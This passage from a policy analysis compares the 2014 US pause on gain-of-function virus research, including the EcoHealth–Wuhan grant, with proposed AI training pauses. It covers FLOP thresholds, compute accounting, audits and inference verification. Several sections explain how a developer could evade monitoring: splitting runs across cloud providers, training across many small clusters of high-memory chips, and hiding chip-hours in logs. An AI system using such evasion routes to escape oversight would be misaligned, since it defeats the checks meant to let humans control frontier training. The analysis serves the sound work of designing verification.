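NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the lead scientists, asking them to assess whether it applied. CRS counted at least 14 institutions among the recipients. The NIH institute concerned had made 1,008 grants in 2013, so the pause affected a very small part of its work.

The number of paused projects changed as NIH and the scientists discussed individual experiments. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said it had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions. Most of the exemptions probably came early. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that two months into the pause, NIH had released five MERS studies and two flu studies and had refused no requests.

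Researchers in the five MERS studies were trying to develop mice in which they could study the human disease. They defended this work at a public meeting that week and won over some sceptics. To qualify for an exception, each study formally had to be urgently necessary. But the pause seems to have covered work that few people thought dangerous, and NIH seems to have used the exception to let that work continue. That was sensible, but it left about half of the paused projects running under a standard that sounds as if few projects should meet it.

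Other scientists stopped work that the rule may not have covered. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the risks for the government, said at a May 2016 meeting that many researchers had stopped because they feared the pause might apply to them (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016). He wanted a contact point where they could find out whether it did. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the original bird flu studies, told NPR (2014) that he needed guidance from NIH on several of his projects.

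Kawaoka's group had also been using a system without live virus, which the pause allowed, to study what helps bird flu adapt to mammals. On the day the pause ended, he said his team would now propose the live-virus experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Like the weapons laboratories during the test moratorium, his group could prepare for experiments it was not allowed to run.

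### The grant for work in Wuhan

Enforcement relied on grantees to judge their own work first and on funders to settle doubtful cases. One example is the grant that later received the most scrutiny. In May 2014, five months before the pause, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, awarded it to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. The Intercept (2023) reports that the grant was worth roughly $3.7 million, of which nearly $600,000 went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

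On 28 May 2016, nineteen months into the pause, NIAID (2016) wrote to EcoHealth that the grant "may include" research covered by the pause. EcoHealth's progress report had prompted the letter. NIAID would withhold the next year's money, due four days later, until it had settled the question. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to send its "determination" of whether the pause applied. It also asked about hybrid viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses, and EcoHealth had already reported making two of them.

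EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on 8 June. He argued that the pause did not apply because the proposed hybrids differed significantly from the SARS virus, which was already known to infect people, according to The Intercept (2021). He also proposed that if a hybrid grew faster than a set benchmark, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it, tell NIAID and take part in deciding what to do next. On 7 July NIAID agreed that the work fell outside the pause and made a similar growth limit a condition. By 2018 the condition required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than one log, or tenfold, better than the natural strain. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of the grant, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), describes these exchanges.

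The origin of the limit was disputed. NIH (2021) told Congress that it had included the limit "out of an abundance of caution". The Intercept then reported from internal notes that NIH had inserted the wording at Daszak's suggestion, and that NIH and Daszak's organisation had worked together to evade further oversight. An NIH spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that NIH had used similar language on other SARS and MERS projects in 2015 and 2016. Both accounts could be true if Daszak proposed a limit that NIH staff already knew. The more serious weakness is that the limit relied on the researchers to measure the growth, recognise a breach and report it.

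NIAID reviewed the grant again in July 2018, under the rules that had replaced the pause, and again found that it needed no outside review. EcoHealth's report for the following year was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until 3 August 2021, after NIH asked for it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the deadline.

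When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have said so immediately. EcoHealth disputed this, saying that the virus had not shown enhanced growth and that the results came from an experiment already described in the previous year's report. NIH could not establish whether it was the same experiment. If it was, NIH had been told of it a year earlier and missed its significance. The inspector general agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it.

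NIH also had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, so it had to request the institute's records through EcoHealth. The institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak, and EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific documents that NIH wanted.

NIH handled the penalties badly too. In April 2020 it terminated EcoHealth's grant "for convenience", a reason federal rules did not accept, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July it had to reinstate the grant, but suspended it the same day. Three years later it restarted a smaller version without the hybrid viruses, as UNMC's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago* describes.

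HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding in September 2023 and began proceedings against EcoHealth in May 2024, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reported that HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years in January 2025. That was more than five years after the missing report was due. According to the House Oversight Committee's press release *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), the evidence came from a congressional investigation rather than from NIH's routine monitoring.

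### Whether the work counted

People who disagree about whether NIH paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan often use different definitions of the term. The government's 2014 explanation covered any modification that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity". Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic in 2024 that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there in this generic sense, but not the kind its rules regulated.

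It is harder to say whether the work met the regulatory definition. NIH says it did not, because nobody had shown that these bat coronaviruses could infect humans. Ebright, a molecular biologist and long-standing critic of such research, testified to the Senate that it did (Ebright 2024). He said that the Wuhan researchers built new viruses that were better at infecting human cells, grew faster and were more lethal, and that anyone could reasonably have anticipated this.

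These positions differ on whether a bat virus related to SARS should count as a potential pandemic pathogen before it has infected anybody, and on what a reasonable scientist would have expected in 2016. On the first question, NIH's answer follows the wording closely but fits awkwardly with a project meant to find out which bat viruses might spread to people. The later breach of the growth limit doesn't settle the second question, because the limit concerned actual results and the pause concerned expected ones. NIAID's staff at first thought the pause might apply, so the question was at least open. The inspector general took no position on it because the audit did not assess the science.

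The dispute between Ebright and NIH over the rules does not settle where COVID-19 came from, because either reading is compatible with the pandemic starting with an infected animal or in a laboratory. NIH told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically very distant from the one that causes COVID-19.

### The rules that replaced it

NSABB recommended in 2016 that the government focus on research likely to produce a virus that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and give it an extra review before funding it. On 19 December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. The same day, HHS published a review process generally known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

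Under P3CO, staff at the funding agency looked for proposals likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and referred them to a panel in HHS. The panel applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward, but thought the criterion about safer methods would exclude very little. He argued that only the dangerous experiment can show whether one particular strain could evolve to spread easily. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected to the exemption for surveillance work, because a new strain is just as dangerous when it is made for surveillance. Inglesby would have preferred to see the process working before the pause ended.

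Collins did not consider the change very significant. NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments throughout the pause, and he called P3CO "just a way of regularizing the process".

The HHS panel saw only the projects that funding agencies referred, and they referred so few that it had examined only about three by early 2023. The inspector general found that NIAID had told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding what to send to its internal review committee. But in April 2020, when staff noticed a possible enhanced pathogen in another EcoHealth proposal, they asked EcoHealth for more information and decided within a week of their first query that no further review was needed. The proposal therefore never reached NIAID's committee or the HHS panel.

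NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023) proposed a broader system. The White House published one in May 2024 that covered more pathogens and required research institutions, as well as funders, to review proposals. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

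The replacement came almost fifteen months later, at the end of July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives its main terms. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity. The policy covers all pathogens, and an independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful projects. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for five years. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed instructions.

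Forty projects halted since 2025 remain stopped. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter rules for years, thinks the new policy could be too lax or too strict because it is vague about how to weigh risks and benefits. Other supporters of regulation share that worry, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). NIH (2026) is redrafting its general biosafety rules, which date from the aftermath of the recombinant DNA pause, to cover all biohazards.

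### Where the gaps came from

The 2014 pause ended because the government replaced it with a review process. No laboratory is known to have openly defied it, and at least some projects stayed stopped for its full length. But the government had unusual advantages. It could enforce the halt by withholding money, the researchers depended on it for their other grants, and stopping 21 projects cost little. Nobody checked whether privately funded laboratories had stopped, so their compliance is unknown.

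Some of the trouble came from the definition. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" required people to predict an experiment's result, which led to errors in both directions. The definition stopped mouse studies that NIH soon had to release and frightened off scientists whose work it may not have covered, but it also left room to argue that a hybrid of bat viruses was not a SARS virus. A list of banned experiments reduces the need for prediction, but the tuberculosis projects suggest that a broad list can cover a lot of harmless work.

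The lack of independent checks did more damage in the EcoHealth case. EcoHealth argued its own case, and the agency that had chosen the project accepted the argument. EcoHealth then had to report its own breaches, based on results from a laboratory that NIH could not visit or question directly. An outside reviewer in 2016 might well have agreed with NIAID about the definition. But an inspector with access to the Wuhan records while the institute was still cooperating could have seen the growth results without waiting for a report. The independent board created in 2026 addresses the problem of an agency judging a project it chose. It is less clear that the board will help with the reliance on self-reporting, since judging proposals is a different job from checking what a laboratory did.

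The last gap was that the pause relied on federal funding, so it could not bind privately funded research. NSABB recommended in 2016 that oversight apply to all gain-of-function research of concern in the United States, whoever paid for it, and Lipsitch wanted the halt itself extended to private money. Ten years later, the government still needs Congress to pass a law before it can do this. The gap was tolerable for research that depends heavily on public grants. Frontier AI companies pay for their training runs with private money, so a pause on them would first need the legal authority over private work that this pause lacked.

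## What the pause would forbid, and what it would exempt

The governments that stopped nuclear testing never defined a test, which left room for hydronuclear experiments. The officials who paused virus research wrote a definition, but it depended on what a scientist could reasonably anticipate. Most proposals for an AI pause would instead forbid training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about, but how much inspectors have to check depends on which computation counts toward it and how high it is set.

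### Where to put the limit

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

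MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that training computation is a workable substitute for measuring a model's ability. A developer can estimate the total before starting, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. But computation tracks ability only roughly, because better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from less computation.

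*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that specify a limit: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table gives training limits in FLOP and cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, converted from operations per second.

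| Proposal | Training banned above | Training allowed with oversight | Post-training | Chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Banned above 10²³ | Monitored above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No range given | No separate limit | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Licence needed for changes that increase ability | Licensed above about 100, banned above about 10,000 |
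| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | No separate limit | Licensed above about 1,000, banned above about 100,000 |

The highest and lowest bans, at 10²⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban at 10²⁷ would have stopped no training run known to have been done by 2025, since Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's list, took about half that much. It would probably catch the biggest runs of 2026. A ban at 10²⁴ would forbid training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴. A run at the lower limit costs around a million dollars.

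MIRI chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training grows, but those measurements apply only to fixed algorithms and data, and don't show which abilities appear when. MIRI also expected any treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and algorithms would improve in the meantime.

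The low limit makes checking harder because a data centre could reach it sooner. A site with 100,000 H100s needs almost ten months to do 10²⁷ FLOP but only about seven hours to do 10²⁴, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits are easier to monitor, but gave this little weight.

A pause would also need a rule for counting operations, because a developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could argue that two of its operations should count as one 16-bit operation. The MIRI draft counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

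### More training on old models, and many small runs

A ban on large new runs would leave existing models in place, and developers could improve them with post-training. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop large modifications. Their draft agreement therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10²³ FLOP.

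The 10²³ limit is easier to break in secret than the main limit of 10²⁴. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because so few chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed, they would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. The draft also applies the limit to each run, and its definitions don't make clear whether successive runs on one model are counted together. Inspectors could still refuse a second run, because any run above 10²² needs their approval.

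Developers can also split one run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting limit, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls "compute structuring". The name comes from money launderers, who break up deposits for the same reason. Detecting a split run requires adding up all the compute used for one model, which means the cloud companies must share records about their customers.

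Adding up the computation used to train one model would still miss the experiments that go into designing it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, considers a cap on all the computation that a researcher or company may use, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. Inspectors would then need only a reliable total and would not have to decide which calculations form a single run. But the cap would also restrict work unrelated to frontier AI. If the rule exempted that work, inspectors would again have to sort one kind of work from another.

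### Repairing the 16-chip rule

Developers also spread large runs over several sites, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). A limit on a run's total compute covers this easily when the sites are large and known to inspectors. It is harder to apply to a run spread over many sites that are each too small to report.

Training one model across several groups of chips over the internet would normally be too slow. Each group keeps its own copy of the model, learns from its own share of the data, and exchanges corrections with the others so that the copies stay alike. Data centres use connections of 400 gigabits a second or more for this. In newer methods, each group works alone for a number of steps before sending a heavily compressed correction. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates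 that such a run could work over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second.

The original MIRI draft required registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network, so it already covered distributed training. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, an evader could collect thousands of chips in small groups, each below the reporting limit, and deny any link to the others if inspectors found one group.

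Rahman built a simulator to test how far an evader could get this way and found that memory mattered a great deal. Each group of chips has to hold a copy of the model, so the group's memory limits the model's size. If the model is too small, further training adds little. The original rule counted only speed, so it favoured using older chips with plenty of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, while the H100s have 1,280.

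In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, under which a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. MIRI estimated that the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full paper, a month later, also estimates five times as many sites, but an extra cost of about 50 percent for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI described the loophole as closed, while Rahman writes that the limit makes evasion expensive but not impossible.

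Rahman's figures support the more cautious description. In the simulator, the cheapest way to pass the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is to run two groups of 16 H100s for about two years, on hardware costing $1.6 million. Each group has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new test catches neither. The test works better at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the cheapest route used 34 groups of a chip with more memory than the test allows.

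The method becomes very inefficient for larger models. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 groups and $3.8 billion of hardware, and the model would be only as good as one from a well-designed normal run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All of these results are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind reached 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the experiments behind the simulator's main settings used at most 16 groups.

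*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This objection is strong against a limit of 10²⁴, since two racks of chips in separate buildings can break it. It is much weaker against a limit of 10²⁷, because an evader would need far more than 4,700 secret sites.

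### Better algorithms

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, and MIRI thinks recent data show a faster fall. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B after 2.8 million hours of chip time. The Meta model took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but there would still be a gap even if they were off by a fair amount.

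A fixed limit therefore becomes weaker every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the MIRI draft doesn't monitor runs that small. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the limit and lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than before. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for thirty days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree. But each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rule, which are harder to find.

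Limits on computing power might slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. To find out how much, Barnett used the original papers to estimate the hardware behind 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

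The estimate leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and all post-training work, so the research took more computation than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would need less hardware than the estimate implies, because they would economise or run the same chips for longer. The hardware used to develop new ideas was roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap might slow progress more than the historical record suggests. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

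### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training, because they worry that steady improvement, sudden jumps, or entirely different approaches to AI could reduce the number of chips needed. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, or about two years' normal progress. They argue that without restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and that monitoring those computers would be neither clearly possible nor morally desirable.

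The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training methods, better AI chips and better ways to make them, because these would weaken verification. An international body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring, but parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

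It is doubtful that anyone could enforce this. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, which was enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied. AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to notice than scientists.

Scher argues that a ban is still worth trying because many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier must eventually run bigger, more visible tests. Perhaps a few tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

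A ban that only slowed algorithmic progress could still help a pause considerably. After corresponding with the people who wrote the draft, Rahman assumes that restrictions would reduce algorithmic progress from threefold a year to about 1.5-fold. The fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would then take about eleven years instead of four. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a few secret discoveries could undo much of the added time.

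The objection that a pause would restrict scientific freedom is harder to answer with numbers. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, and that narrow rules and international oversight could limit abuse. This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is close and dangerous, because anyone who doubts that would see a certain loss of freedom in exchange for protection from an unlikely threat.

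American law has a precedent for restricting technical information, but its strength is uncertain. Since 1946 the government has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine violates free speech. An AI rule would reach much further into ordinary computer science than nuclear secrecy does. During the virus pause, scientists stopped work that the pause may not have covered, and a vague ban on improving AI could easily have the same effect.

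### Exemptions

Nearly every proposal would let companies keep running their existing models. This would preserve most of the benefits people already get from AI and give countries a reason to join, but it would also keep the chips switched on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a slowdown in which a company devotes 51 percent of its computing power to customers and 20 percent to improving its models. More than half of the company's chips would then be doing exempt work, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training on identical hardware. They would also need to know whether the company was saving customers' conversations for training.

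Inspectors might also have to monitor how companies use their existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance research much by themselves, but by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If he is right, a company could make progress during a pause by using its existing models for research, and inspectors would find that much harder to police than to check that no new training run had started.

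Safety research has an even stronger claim to exemption, since a pause is largely meant to buy time for it. But the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety, though they admit they can't give a crisp definition. As a check, companies would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. Dean and Larsen's strict test would be easier to audit, but it would also hold up some of the research the pause is supposed to help.

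The MIRI draft would let its technical body approve larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, though either the United States or China could veto any approval. Inspectors would then need to confirm that each model was used only for its approved purpose.

Small academic runs are easy to exempt because nobody has to check them. The MIRI draft would let anyone train below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Sixteen H100s can reach that limit in about a week. Models trained below it have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. However, half of the innovations Barnett studied could still be developed under the exemption.

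Academics who wanted to do a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Large companies would find this a nuisance, but a university group with medical records or a small budget might give up.

Armies and intelligence agencies will want exemptions too, and some have a fair argument, because they own large computers that do no AI work and foreign inspectors could learn military secrets from them. Scher and colleagues do not exempt these sites but would use more automated checks and give inspectors less physical access. States might refuse to join without such a concession. But a secret government project is one of the main violations the agreement is meant to prevent, and the concession would put the weakest checks on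 the places best able to hide one.

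## Compute accounting: checking what declared chips are doing

A pause that exempts some work leaves chips running, so verifiers need to know what those chips are doing. Compute accounting means recording how many AI chips exist, who holds them and what they were used for, in a form that others can check. As in a financial audit, the totals have to add up. A chip can run for at most 24 hours a day, so the number of chips limits the chip-hours available. A company that secretly trains a model has to hide the chip-hours it used somewhere in its accounts.

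### Balancing the books

The account starts with a register giving each chip's type, owner and location. Cloud companies' bills and usage logs could supply much of it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable now, but each company records only its own customers' work.

The operator then logs every job. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the entry for a research job includes the chips and hours it used, its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. The entry for customer traffic includes which model answered and whether the conversations were later used in training. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into categories, and the operator compares the total chip-hours logged with the chip-hours the registered chips had available.

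An operator could still invent entries, so auditors have to test them. The operator must also be unable to rewrite the log after learning which entries the auditors have picked, so it hands over hashes of its records as the work happens and keeps the records. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file and doesn't reveal the contents. Auditors later choose entries at random, and the operator has to produce records that match the hashes.

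*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the next step as recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of reported work to check that it produces the reported result. The operator would enter the chosen records into a secure facility, where equipment would repeat the work and release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed on.

Auditors can reduce their work by checking only a sample of the records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 percent of the records were false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But one record might cover ten chips for a minute and another 50,000 chips for a month, so auditors would do better to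 sample by chip-hour.

Here is a small example with invented round numbers. A company registers 10,000 H100s and reports on 100 days of work.

| Use of the chips (invented figures) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips for 2,400 hours | 24 million |
| Answering customers | 18 million |
| Small permitted experiments | 3 million |
| Switched off or under repair | 2 million |
| Missing from the log | 1 million |

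At 40 percent of its advertised speed, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour:

(9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The missing million hours could therefore conceal a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Suppose crash reports and power readings then account for 700,000 of those hours. The other 300,000 would allow about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold for training a new model but four times the draft's limit on further training of an existing one.

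The logged hours need a margin for error too. If auditors test 300 randomly chosen chip-hours from the 23 million in the log and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the log, or 230,000 hours, is false. Together with the 300,000 unexplained hours, that allows for a possible 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden training, which is still below the ban. The possible total would exceed the ban after two such periods, so auditors would have to keep a running total. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to audit, because a run of that size takes about 700 million chip-hours, roughly thirty times as many as this company logged.

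*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the goal in the same way: a data centre's operator should be able to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. It warns that this argument is hard to make with most methods of identifying what chips are doing. One reason is that a chip answering customers often has spare capacity, which an operator could use for hidden training at the same time without adding any hours to the log.

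### Published accounts with an outside auditor

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that companies start with verified compute allocation disclosures. Every two weeks or so, each company would publish how it had divided its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown with these shares:

| Use of the company's compute | Before | During the slowdown |
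|---|---|---|
| Improving its models | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 66 percent includes 2 percent for customer conversations that the company later uses in training. If these weren't counted, a company could move some of its data collection into customer service and appear to have slowed down.

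Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. Such estimates depend on how much research slows when it has less computing power. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) guesses that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the self-improvement phase six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now.

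In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any slowdown short of switching the chips off needs accounts like these, because a company could break nearly any rule on chips that nobody is watching. For example, if a rule made a company wait before using a new model in its own research, auditors would have to confirm that none of the company's internal chips were running the model, and that the company wasn't getting the same help from a model it had already released to customers.

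The public would see percentages, conversion rates between chip types, an error estimate and descriptions of a random sample of projects. A rival could learn something about the company's priorities from these. The auditors would see far more, including code and datasets. A company might give that access to an accountant under its own country's law, but it would be unlikely to give it to a rival government.

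Dean and Larsen concede that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack and worry especially about work done on outside computing power and research that staff have misclassified. Neither requires an outright lie, since employees with a target to meet can convince themselves that a convenient label is correct. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company to keep their conversations, so auditors have no transcripts to check.

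Dean and Larsen think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the error for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass MIRI's limit in about seven hours. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had cut its research from 66 percent of its compute to around 20 percent, but it couldn't confirm that the company had stopped training.

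Companies could start keeping and publishing these accounts now. Dean and Larsen propose including them initially in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial filings, where a false statement carries more liability. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail.

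### Checking that chips only run finished models

Inference-only verification is meant to show that monitored chips only run permitted, finished models. It would suit a pause that stopped all training but let people keep using existing AI.

Auditors can check inference more easily than training because the model stays the same. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by a weighted random draw. If the operator records the seed, the number that fixes those draws, a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should write almost the same reply. If the operator had used another model or disguised stolen data as a reply, the text would contain many tokens that the declared model was very unlikely to choose. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed this check in *Defending against model weight exfiltration* to stop thieves from smuggling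 a model out of a company inside the model's replies.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker check that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. It was designed for a cloud service that might substitute a cheaper model, which is a much weaker opponent than a state hiding a training run.

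Two honest runs rarely match exactly, because small differences in how chips round their calculations can change a token. In current prototypes, about 1 percent of tokens differ. A discussion under the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* was about whether an operator could use this margin to produce 1 percent of its output with an undeclared model and then train on that output. One participant replied that honest differences are spread across every reply, while a reply from the wrong model would differ nearly everywhere, so checking each reply as a whole would expose it. That seems right, though an operator could still alter a few tokens in each reply. Auditors can measure how improbable each altered token is, which leaves little room to send anything useful this way.

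Recomputation covers only the work the operator reports. To catch unreported work on the same chips, verifiers could watch the traffic in and out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would tap every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic, and the operator would later have to match randomly chosen hashes to declared work. It would also reset the timing and routing details of each message, since an operator could hide signals in them. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything sent to the verifier, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device is meant to keep a secretly trained model from leaving by cable. It would not stop the training itself, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost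 about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months.

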